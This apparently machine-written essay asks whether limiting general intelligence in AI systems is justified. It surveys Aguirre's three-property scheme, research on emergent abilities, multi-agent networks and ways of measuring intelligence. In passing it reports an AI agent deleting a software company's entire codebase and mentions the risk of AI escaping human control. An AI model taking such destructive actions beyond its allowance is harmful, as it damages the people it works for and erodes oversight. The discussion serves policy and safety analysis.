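# Is it justified to limit general intelligence in computer systems?

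## What would be limited, and in what sense

General intelligence is the ability to learn and do well at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. For most of the history of computing, no program had much of it. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Since the early 2020s, a handful of companies have built systems that use the same underlying model to write software, draft contracts, interpret images and prove theorems. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want them to stop short of that, either by designing systems so that general intelligence does not arise or by holding it back once it begins to. Opponents reply that such limits would not work, or that they would give up too much that is useful.

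### How training produces breadth

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A neural network, the kind of system behind nearly all current AI, contains billions or trillions of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training algorithm sets these weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. In image recognition, for example, the network receives a photograph and produces a probability for each possible label. The training algorithm computes a score from the probability assigned to the correct label, works out which small changes to the weights would improve that score, and makes them. It repeats this with one photograph after another, an enormous number of times.

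Language models learn by much the same procedure, except that the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to stop the development of AGI, estimated in his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that training the leading models of the time took 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, that would take around a billion years.

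Aguirre thinks predicting text well takes so many different abilities that it is misleading to call language models narrow just because they predict words, as some people have. The training text includes case notes, court judgments, computer programs and worked physics problems. A network that can do some physics will predict the last line of a worked problem better than one that cannot, so training pushes the weights towards doing physics, and likewise towards law and programming. Developers then broaden the model further with reinforcement learning, in which people or automated checks reward it for good work on many kinds of task. Because this breadth comes from the data and the scoring, engineers cannot limit it just by leaving out a component.

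A narrow system is competent in only one or a few domains and needs retraining before it can take on anything else. It can still surprise its developers, but only within its domain, as when a strong chess program finds moves that no grandmaster foresaw. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and people can put it to many uses. Even the kinds of things it will do are hard to foresee. Many systems fall between the two. Aguirre points out that "human level" is not much help as a dividing line, since people differ enormously and a machine may be far better than them at arithmetic but far worse at something else.

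Not everyone agrees that today's large models count as general. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) argues that making models bigger yields only "broader narrow intelligence", because people still have to choose the model's design and settings, and the model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. Formal measures of intelligence, some of which reward quick learning over accumulated skill, give this kind of doubt more weight. But Kriuk grants that large models cover an extraordinary variety of tasks. That range matters most in a decision about limits. A system that can do the work of both a virologist and a programmer raises the same worries whether or not it can change its own structure.

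### Autonomy, generality and competence

To avoid the vagueness of "AGI", Aguirre splits it into three properties and asks how much of each a system has. Autonomy is how far the system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Competence is how well it does a given task. Aguirre calls this last property "intelligence", which can be confused with general intelligence as a whole.

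AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has very high competence but almost no autonomy or breadth, because it does one thing, when a scientist asks. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous, since it works unsupervised all afternoon, but it has little breadth or competence. Neither system is hard to control. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would combine high autonomy with high competence. It could kill people, but it would be unlikely to escape human control in any larger sense, because it could only drive. Aguirre thinks the risks are most acute when all three properties are high, a combination that he considered unique to humans in early 2025. This combination makes people so effective, and it would also allow a machine to replace them wholesale.

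The attraction of the scheme is that it offers more than one place to intervene. In May 2026 more than a hundred people from AI companies, universities and governments in 13 countries met in Singapore and drew up a consensus on priorities for AI safety research. They adopted Aguirre's three properties and attached a direction of research to each:

- To limit autonomy, developers can confine an agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) to a "sandbox", a closed environment that restricts what its actions can affect. The group had in mind accidents such as one in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.
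- To limit generality, they can use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability that a model already has, or keep the relevant material out of the training data to begin with.
- To limit competence, they can match the system to the job. Many people ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas, and do not need the strongest model available for that.

These directions do not all limit general intelligence in the strict sense. A sandbox restricts what a model can reach but leaves its intelligence unchanged. Unlearning, as developers practise it, removes one hazardous subject, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens, and leaves a model that can still do thousands of other things. Either measure may satisfy someone who worries about the combination of properties. But someone who thinks a broad and highly competent system is dangerous however tightly its owners confine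 it will want to limit the breadth or the competence itself, which is a much larger demand.

Aguirre concedes in a note that the three properties are not independent, and that pushing hard on any one of them tends to raise the others. It may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent of sorts once a programmer writes a short program that runs its answers as commands on a computer and sends back the results. A limit on one property therefore has to be rechecked as the other two grow.

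### Different things that "limiting" can mean

Preventing general intelligence means building systems in which it never arises, for instance by training a network only on protein structures. Holding it back means stopping or slowing its growth in systems that already have some, which is messier because someone must judge how much is too much. Aguirre similarly distinguishes developments that governments should prohibit from those they should manage. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability across the board, and he wants the definitions there to be as precise as possible. General-purpose systems below that level already exist, so he would have institutions manage them, which involves grey areas.

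It also matters a great deal whom a limit binds. A hospital that buys a narrow tool for reading scans, instead of a general assistant, has limited one system. It needs nobody's permission and can change its mind if the choice turns out badly. A rule for a whole industry binds people who never agreed to it and takes general systems away from those who would have used them well, so it needs a stronger justification. But a company that restrains only its own models may lose its customers to a rival that does not. Countries face the same problem. Aguirre notes that developers can generally get round a local prohibition by moving, so he thinks the ban on superintelligence has to be international, starting with the United States and China. His proposed caps on the computing power that goes into any model would apply to everyone, while the strictest legal liability would fall only on systems that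 combine all three properties, which gives each developer a reason to leave one of them out.

A limit on general intelligence could be permanent or temporary, and a temporary one would give up only the benefits that general systems would have brought while it lasted. Aguirre asks for restraint "at least for a while", until people understand the systems well enough to control them and the public has had a say. He leaves open that humanity might later choose to build some controllable form of AGI. This makes his position easier to defend than a permanent ban, but he still has to explain what would count as enough understanding. Temporary limits can also end sooner than intended, since cheaper hardware and better algorithms make any fixed cap on computing power less effective over time.

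### Where things stand in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a measure of progress that bears on all three properties. It uses 240 projects, most of them already completed by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and some had taken more than a hundred. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A high rate requires breadth, because the projects fall into 23 categories of work, as well as competence and a fair amount of independence.

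In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the figure was 16.1%, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on general release.

Even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required dealing with other people, which is a large part of most jobs. When the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Yet one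 of those models, Fable 5.2, has solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" seems about right for a model that can do original physics but falls short of the standard for employees in everyday work.

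It is too late to prevent general intelligence from arising in computers, at least on the everyday definition, because systems with a good deal of it are already on sale. Aguirre's "full" AGI is a much higher bar. It would do essentially every cognitive task as well as the best human experts and also learn new skills. A model that fails more than half of a set of freelance projects has not reached that level. People can still decide whether to limit further growth in general intelligence, and where to use narrower systems instead of general ones.

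### The argument for limits

Set out in steps, the case for limiting general intelligence runs as follows.

1. General intelligence can arise in a computer system without anyone intending it.
2. General intelligence in computer systems would bring grave risk.
3. People can limit it.
4. The limits would cost less than the risk.
5. Therefore, limiting it is justified.

The claim about unintended origins matters even though companies are pursuing AGI on purpose, because it affects how far the limits have to extend. If general intelligence developed only when people tried to build it, a rule against trying would be enough. But if it can also arise as a by-product, the limits have to cover people who only meant to build a better translator or coding assistant.

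For Aguirre, the "grave risk" includes the concentration of power in a few companies, the rapid automation of most office work, new means of mass destruction, war between great powers, and the loss of human control over the systems. Some of these risks would remain even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

The argument holds only if "limit" means the same thing throughout, and its meaning can easily shift. Removing a model's knowledge of pathogens is feasible and fairly cheap, but it does almost nothing to address the concentration of power or the loss of control. A worldwide cap on computing power would affect both, but it would cost far more, and it is much less certain that anyone could enforce it. The argument could well succeed for one of these limits and fail for the other.

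## Can general intelligence arise without being intended?

People who say general intelligence could arise by accident may mean different things. Some mean that models pick up abilities nobody trained them for. Some add that these abilities appear abruptly as models get bigger, with little warning. Others mean that many limited systems, once connected, can do far more together than any one alone. Writers on AI call all of this "emergence", though some complexity scientists use the word more strictly. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the case for limits does not depend on all of them.

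### Abilities that nobody trained for

Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and nobody set out to teach it arithmetic. It was trained in several sizes, measured in parameters (here, much the same as weights), which let researchers compare small versions with large ones. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

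*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities it calls emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. In most cases, the tester put a few worked examples into the prompt and asked for one more answer, without further training. Large models could unscramble words or answer questions in Persian this way, while small ones did no better than guessing.

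One of their cases shows that even developers could misjudge what a model needed. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, which beat chance through greater scale alone, without such a change in design.

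A language model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly with size that developers can calculate in advance how much computing power they need for a given improvement. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day. A company can therefore be confident that a bigger model will be better overall without knowing which specific abilities it will have.

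A developer may not know what a model can do even after training it, since an ability can stay hidden until someone asks for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell adventure stories. Players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. As Ganguli and colleagues point out, a product that seemed to have one purpose in effect gave its users the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

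A sceptical reply is that most of these abilities are really one ability, in-context learning, which is the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. Lu and colleagues tested models from four families, including GPT-3, on 22 tasks without such examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, reports that the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memory and one that tested grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities depended on in-context learning, and that further training to follow instructions had not produced real reasoning.

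Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds, since newer models do well on grade-school mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science questions. They are right that Lu and colleagues' result is little evidence of what the best models can now do. But the newer models are weaker evidence for unintended abilities than they seem, because their developers used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, so their success on hard problems was intended.

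Lu and colleagues' finding is also less reassuring than it sounds. If they are right, the many surprising abilities come from a single one, the ability to take on an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples. This is a good part of what people mean by general intelligence, and it would make a model more general than a large set of unrelated skills would. It developed in networks trained only to predict text.

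### Whether abilities arrive abruptly

The jump from 8% to 80% looks alarming on a graph because a regulator who had tested only the smaller models would have seen almost no sign of the ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer consists of five symbols and counts as correct only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. The table shows how this probability changes as *p* improves.

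| Accuracy per symbol | Answers fully correct | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The model improves steadily from row to row, and the number of wrong symbols falls gradually. Yet the share of correct answers rises from 8% to 77%, nearly the same leap as in GPT-3's addition. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but their measurements on GPT-3 followed the pattern fairly well. When they rescored its answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of symbols that needed correcting, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases, and found that more than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under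 two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they did not think this explained everything, since it could not be used to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

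Schaeffer and colleagues' preferred measure can also give odd results. Berti and colleagues use the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 scores well because only one digit is wrong, even though it is off by 7000. Which measure is better depends on what the answer is for. Partial credit is useful to a researcher who wants to forecast progress. But someone who needs a working program, or wants to break into a computer system, gets little from code that is 95% correct and does not run. So even if the underlying skill improves smoothly, what people can do with the model can change fairly suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and say they are not claiming that models cannot have emergent abilities.

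Later work has found some jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of examination questions at different points in training. Their performance stayed flat until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose, even on measures that gave partial credit. However, Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve standard tests and found no sharp jump on any test. Performance improved continuously but unevenly, and on a few tests the largest models did worse.

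Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in chance details, such as their starting weights. Each learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and was then tested on 40-digit numbers. Most networks either did well on the test or could hardly do it at all. Once the networks were large enough to learn the task at all, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone training only one network of each size could easily have seen a sudden leap, because one run happened to fail and the next to succeed. The split between success and failure remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, so the scoring had not created it.

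*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) showed what changes inside a network when this happens. The researchers studied five sizes of a language model called Pythia, with ten training runs of each. One task was to notice that a sequence had begun to repeat and to continue it correctly. For much of the training, a model gave the right answer almost no probability, and then the probability rose sharply within a short stretch. The timing of this jump varied between runs, though it came earlier on average in larger models and never came in some runs of the small ones. It coincided with a change in the network's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts towards the next prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the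 jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the jump reflected a real change in the network and not just a quirk of measurement.

The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has trained a leading commercial model hundreds of times to see how often an ability appears, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly. Most likely, some abilities do appear suddenly within a single training run, while the chance that they appear rises smoothly with model size.

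This somewhat helps anyone who wants to set limits. A developer could train several small models and count how many acquire a worrying ability, instead of testing one and being reassured if it fails. If two out of ten small models can do something dangerous, the large one very probably can too. But this method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test for.

### General ability from many limited systems

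All of this concerns single models, but an older worry is that intelligence might arise from the connections between computers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting a few settings.

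Vinge did not explain how the waking up would happen, and his mention of users, though in brackets, is important. One of his examples was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, which helped the people who ran computers solve problems that none of them could have solved alone. The general intelligence in this example belonged to the people. A network of humans with good communications can do more than one human, but this does not show that the machines would become generally intelligent without the humans.

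Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a more definite account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general ability belongs to a collection of services rather than to any single machine. One service translates, another designs circuits, and another plans deliveries. The collection becomes general because it can also develop new services for tasks that no existing service covers, so the range of tasks keeps growing. Agents that pursue goals are among the things it can produce, but the collection as a whole need not have a goal of its own.

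Drexler meant this partly as reassurance. If a collection of bounded services can deliver everything people want from AGI, there is little reason to build a single powerful agent, which would be harder to control. This supports the case for limits, since it suggests that people could give up general agents without giving up much. But it also means that a rule against general systems might not prevent general ability, because every service could pass inspection as narrow. Drexler also thought the services could be dangerous, because they could help bad actors or make it easier to build the agents they were supposed to replace.

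Drexler's services grow under human direction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers what might happen without it. The paper suggests that AGI, which it defines as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall well short of it. In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A splits up the request. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then puts the results together.

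They also explain why people might build such networks without aiming at AGI. The strongest models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised ones that are good enough. Shared communication standards let these agents find and hire one another. General ability could then build up slowly as more agents joined, or arrive quickly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work. There might be no clear moment when it arrived, and so nobody responsible for noticing it. The network might pay humans to do the narrow tasks it could not do itself.

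The financial report example supports this less than it first appears to. A team of agents that produces financial reports is still narrow, since it has only one more capability than its members. To be general, the network would have to cope with a wide range of tasks, including ones that no one had set it up for. Something would have to break an unfamiliar problem into parts and work out which agents could handle each one, which is itself a rather general skill. If Agent A has that skill, much of the network's generality is in Agent A, where a developer put it and an inspector could find it. Tomašev and colleagues reply that there may be no Agent A, because agents could buy skills from one another in a market. Human markets achieve things that no participant understands, but their participants are already generally intelligent.

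Some evidence suggests that groups of agents have properties their individual members lack. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Riedl and colleagues found signs that groups of language-model agents held information about a task that no single member could supply. In the mathematical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better routing of messages can tip a group into system-wide coordination even if no agent has changed. If real networks behaved like this, tests of individual agents would not detect the change. Neither result shows a group of narrow systems becoming general, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are writing about future networks, not present ones.

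In September 2026, a system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in the largest demonstration so far of what agents can do together. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The system proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages.

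This is an impressive example of scale, but it does not show generality arising from narrow parts, because every agent ran on the same general-purpose model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than its best public model at the time. Staff also helped organise the agents. They divided them into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent given the same amount of computing, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the model. The case fits better with *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which suggests that when agents are already general, their collective intelligence may grow with their number and with how much they interact.

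One detail bears on unintended ability, because it shows that OpenAI underestimated a model it had trained and was running to find out how good it was at mathematics. The company had also given its agents some problems that it thought easier, including a related question about fluids without friction. About 100 agents solved that question in roughly 50 hours, which the company says "surprised us". It moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes only after that.

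People dispute how much of the achievement belongs to the agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a similar method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams drew heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The 10,000 agents therefore started from a strategy that two people had spent years developing, so their success looks a little less like intelligence arising on its own.

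### Which of these claims the case for limits needs

The case for limits depends on abilities arising unintentionally, whether or not they arise abruptly. Even if every ability grew smoothly and could always be predicted with the right measure, a company building a coding assistant could end up with a model able to provide a good deal of information about poisons, because nobody at the company had thought to measure that. If abilities came in sudden leaps, but only the ones developers were aiming for, a rule against trying to build general intelligence would still be enough.

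How abruptly a dangerous ability can appear affects how much safety margin a limit needs. If it can appear between one model and the next, the limit has to be set well below the point where trouble is likely, but if it grows gradually, developers can go closer to that point and keep testing. The claim about groups of agents affects what the limits should apply to, because if general ability ever arose in a network of narrow systems, rules based on testing one model at a time would miss it. For now, that possibility is a reason to monitor large networks of agents, but the evidence is too thin to justify restricting narrow systems.

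Unintended abilities are still different from unintended generality. GPT-3's arithmetic was a surprise, but OpenAI wanted a model with many uses and chose to train a large network on text about almost everything. No one has reported that AlphaFold, which was trained on protein data, can do unrelated work such as drafting contracts. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people who train a large network on broad material may get far more breadth than their purpose requires. They may have good reasons to use such material even for a narrow purpose. Drexler notes, for example, that translation systems learn from open-ended text, and that wide knowledge of the world can improve a translation.

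General intelligence can arise unintended in a limited sense, but by late 2026 it is difficult to call that an accident. Every serious developer knows that broad training at scale produces broad ability, so developers can roughly foresee the breadth, even though they cannot list the specific abilities beforehand. A rule based on what developers say they are building would miss a system that was meant to be a translator but turned out to be general. To cover such a system, the rule would have to be based on the training data and computing power, or on tests of what the finished model can do.

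## Is capability enough for intelligence?

Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but critics of AI have long argued that no number of tasks is enough to make a system intelligent. If they are right, the broad abilities that models gain from large-scale training may not be the beginning of a general intelligence that needs limiting.

### Faster machines and smarter ones

An early version of this argument was a reply to Bill Joy (2000), who called for limits in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He worried most about self-replication, because one self-copying robot or microbe can become a great many, while a bomb goes off only once. He expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the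 personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that robots able to make evolved copies of themselves would be only a small step further. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

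Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, replied that September in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He objected to inferring intelligence from computing power: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He saw nothing in research at the time that would lead to intelligent machines, and he wanted to wait for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary.

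*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* continued the argument in the same magazine. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, also opposed relinquishment, but he thought Dertouzos was wrong about the machines. He said they were already getting smarter, and that he had recently talked with a German speaker through a computer that translated for both of them. He added that a machine could be dangerous well below human-level intelligence. Software viruses are not very intelligent, yet they copy themselves and do damage. Dertouzos answered that speech systems worked only on restricted subjects, such as the weather or airline bookings, that intelligence meant being able to reason with common sense, and that nobody knew whether machines would ever manage that.

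Dertouzos was right about the software of his day, since a booking program on a faster chip just makes bookings faster. But neural networks do gain new abilities when they are trained with more computing power, and today's systems are no longer limited to a few subjects. His distinction between doing a task and being intelligent does not depend on either of these facts, though, and some scientists still defend it.

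### Doing more with less

The fullest recent defence comes from complexity science, the study of how large systems behave differently from their parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to AI researchers using the word "emergence" for abilities that are sudden or that nobody trained for. In their field, a property is emergent only if it allows a new, much shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. For example, a litre of water contains a vast number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but fluid dynamics can predict the water's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass, without tracking the molecules.

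They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone calls something emergent:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new state calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system itself uses a compressed representation to work more accurately or cheaply.
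4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities that arose from one task can solve different ones.

A sudden jump in test scores does not by itself meet any of these conditions. For example, an unfinished program may fail every test until someone adds the last loop, but people would not call its success emergent.

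Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for instance, generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complicated environment, as brains and economies do. Language models are also knowledge-in systems, which makes claims of emergence harder to establish. Training adjusts their weights to fit an enormous body of human writing, so an impressive answer may reflect that writing more than any new internal organisation.

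For this reason, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. One of their best candidates is OthelloGPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves alone. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. But another study described what the model had learned as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used its internal board to choose moves.

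Even a truly emergent capability would not be intelligence on this account, which defines intelligence as the ability to learn and solve problems quickly, with little energy, using concepts that are easy to modify and reuse. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic and has long outperformed people, but it cannot detect that two of its methods are alike or adapt one of them to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, applied the inverse square law by analogy to gravity, electric charge, light and sound. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at calculation but explains a great deal with a few ideas. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of general intelligence because it requires efficiency as well as breadth.

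One of their examples compares monkeys with humans. Both can learn by trial and error which symbols go together in each of two contexts, and both end up with a similar pattern of brain activity. But a human who is told the rule in a sentence can form that pattern within minutes. They say nobody has yet shown a language model doing the equivalent.

The argument combines two requirements that have different consequences for limits. A system that cannot reuse ideas across problems will fail on tasks that its training did not cover, whereas economy mainly affects what the system costs to run. A model might need a thousand times the energy of a human brain to design a bridge, but the bridge may be just as good. Krakauer and colleagues also say only that intelligence is unproven in language models, and that no theory yet predicts which tasks need a new internal organisation and which need only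 a bigger model.

### Two ways to measure it

Much of the disagreement comes from what people choose to measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. They write the score of an agent π as

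Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate, within some technical limits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

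The weighting is meant to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58, but an intelligent person would not predict that. The formula also gives little credit for excelling at one narrow task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to rewards would get a higher score, because it does slightly better than chance almost everywhere.

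Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weighting.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how much computation an agent uses out of their measure of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This contradicts the "more with less" view. An agent that learns quickly still scores somewhat higher on their measure, because it starts collecting rewards earlier.

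In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence entirely in terms of learning. He observes that people reasonably take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a human, because no one is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with an ability that would also serve for other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can supply the skill directly through built-in knowledge or almost unlimited practice, and much of the intelligence behind a chess program is therefore theirs.

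His measure is therefore a rate. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and the value placed on each one, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from the practice. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. Chollet uses this case to show that the simplest rule that fits past examples may prepare a learner poorly for future ones, which counts against weighting everything by simplicity.

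Suppose that three systems all reach 90% accuracy on the same task. To keep the arithmetic easy, set the difficulty at 1 and count priors and experience in examples. (Chollet counts them in information, so repeated examples that teach a system nothing new do not count against it.)

| System | Prior knowledge, in examples | Examples used in learning | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
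| B | 0 | 10,000,000 | 90% | 0.00000009 |
| C | 10,000,000 | 10 | 90% | 0.00000009 |

System A scores a million times higher than B, although a user who saw only their answers could not tell them apart. System C resembles a language model that picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt. It seems to learn as quickly as A, but it had already learned most of what it needed in earlier training. All three systems are equal if only performance after learning counts.

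Real systems differ in a similar way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests that grew out of Chollet's work, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. One based on learning efficiency may be so strict that it measures aptitude for a particular kind of puzzle. For a decision about limits, performance is the better guide to what a system can do today, while learning efficiency is the better guide to how it will cope with something new.

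### What the models of 2026 can do

Mathematics provides the hardest evidence for a sceptic to explain. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a fairly simple test, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to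 find it.

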